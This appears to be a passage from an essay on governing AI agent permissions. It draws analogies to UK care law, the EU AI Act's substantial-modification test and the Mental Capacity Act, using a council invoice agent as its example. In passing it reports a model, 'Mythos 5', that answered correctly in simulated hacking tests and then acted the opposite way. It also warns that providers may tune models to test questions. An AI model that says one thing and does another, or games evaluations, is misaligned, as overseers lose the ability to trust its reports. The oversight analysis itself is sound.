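An organisation can also limit how long a permission lasts. Access might end when the agent finishes a batch of bills, or after 30 days unless somebody renews it. If an unnoticed change is equally likely on any day, it will leave a 30-day permission out of date for an average of 15 days before renewal. With a yearly review, the average is six months.

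A care plan, by contrast, continues if the council misses the yearly review, and the *Care and support statutory guidance* warns councils not to use reviews to cut support arbitrarily. This is right for the woman of 82, who would otherwise lose her morning help because the council had a backlog. For the invoice agent, it is safer for the permission to lapse by default if a review is missed, because the only effect is that the clerk goes back to approving payments. Under Utah's agreement with Nolla, the relaxed rules likewise end after twelve months.

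If a permission ends only on a fixed date, a change the day after renewal goes unchecked until the next expiry. Renewal can also become a habit, like clicking "allow". The council could reduce the first problem by also ending the permission whenever the model version changes. It could reduce the second by requiring new test results for renewal, not just a signature.

### Changes that legally require a new assessment

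The council would still have to decide which changes matter. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for such a change. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must have it assessed against the Act's requirements. Broadly, a later change is substantial if it was not planned for in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

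Schnurr illustrates this with a shop that buys a system to rank applicants for junior jobs. If the shop starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds in staff attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, the answer is less clear, because the risks may change even though the code and data have not. If the vendor installs a newer model that is noticeably more or less accurate, the answer depends partly on whether the first assessment accounted for such updates.

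Providers therefore have a reason to describe as many future changes as they can in the first assessment. Section 27 of the *Care Act 2014* has no such exemption. The council must reassess the woman if her arthritis gets worse in a way that affects her plan, even if everybody expected it to. The care rule is better for an organisation granting permissions, because a planned update can introduce an error as easily as an unplanned one.

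The EU's test also needs an original assessment to compare with, and Schnurr points out that general-purpose AI systems usually don't have one. If a provider gives such a system tools and more independence, the system may start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

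Abraham and Bucknall propose that the response should depend on how the model has changed. A large shift in its abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would require the provider to update its documentation, and a change to a part such as a filter, a tool or the hidden instructions would go into a public log. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and warn that providers might tune their models to the test questions while behaviour outside the tests drifted.

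These rules help only if the council hears about the change. The *Care and support statutory guidance* suggests that contracts with care companies could require the companies' staff to tell the council when somebody seems to need a review. The council could put the same duty in its contract with the agent's supplier, and also require the supplier to keep the model version fixed and give a month's notice before replacing it.

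### One decision at a time

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, may suit agents better than the needs assessment. It deals with people who may be unable to make decisions for themselves. Under the Act, capacity means being able to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made, so people are not classed as capable or incapable in general. A man with dementia may be able to choose his lunch but not to sell his house, and may manage his bank letters in the morning but not in the evening.

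This is close to what an agent needs, because the invoice agent may be fit to pay an electricity bill but not to change a supplier's bank details, and an update tomorrow may leave it unfit to pay the bill. The Act also allows the effort put into an assessment to vary with the decision. A care worker helping someone to dress needs only a reasonable belief about that person's capacity, while the sale of a house may call for a formal assessment. A permission scheme could similarly use an automatic check for small bills and a human decision for large ones.

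Under the *Care and support statutory guidance*, if a woman loses the capacity to consent to her direct payments, the council should stop paying her, consider paying someone authorised to act for her, and keep her care going in the meantime. If the loss seems temporary, another person may manage the money under close monitoring until she can take control again. If she recovers for good, the council should not stop the other person's payments until it has begun paying her or arranging her care. A council that suspended its invoice agent could similarly have a named clerk ready to take over, so that suppliers were still paid.

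But the Act, like care law, presumes the opposite of least privilege, because it treats adults as having capacity until someone shows otherwise. It also protects a person's right to make unwise decisions, which no council would give its invoice agent.

The test would also transfer badly to agents. The Act asks whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Assessors find this out largely by talking to them. But an agent may give the right answer and then do the opposite, as Mythos 5 did in the simulated hacking tests. The council should ask an equally narrow question, but answer it from records of what the agent has done.

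### What checking each action costs

Deciding on each action separately is slow if a person does it. Suppose the invoice agent handles 600 bills a month and takes 20 actions on each, such as opening a file, searching for an order and writing a draft. A clerk who spent 15 seconds approving each of those 12,000 actions would need 50 hours a month. She could do the whole job by hand in 40 hours if each bill took her four minutes. If she approved only the payments and spent a minute on each, she would need ten hours.

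Tomašev and colleagues accept that closely monitoring high-stakes tasks may cost so much that it is cheaper to give the work to a person. They also borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means how many workers one manager can supervise effectively. An organisation needs to know how many agents a person can oversee before tiredness causes too many errors. A clerk who could approve 600 payments well might approve 3,000 badly, and the organisation would then pay for her mistakes as well as her wages.

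Software can check every action for almost nothing, but only against written rules. It can confirm that a bill is under £200, that the supplier is on the list and that the council tested this version of the model, but not that an unusual repair bill is genuine. Tomašev and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, would reserve the strictest control for actions that nobody can undo. The clerk would then review every payment into a new account, a sample of the small payments, and none of the searches.

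Retesting after a change is also much quicker for an agent than for a person. Mr X's assessment took four months, but the council can rerun its old invoices overnight. Premise 6 therefore depends less on how fast an agent changes than on whether the council can detect the change before losing much money. It usually can if the change affects the error rate on ordinary bills. But 200 invoices, or even 2,000, might not reveal a rare fault or a weakness to a trick that no fraudster has yet tried, and the council would have no reason to think that last month's assurance on those points still held after the update.
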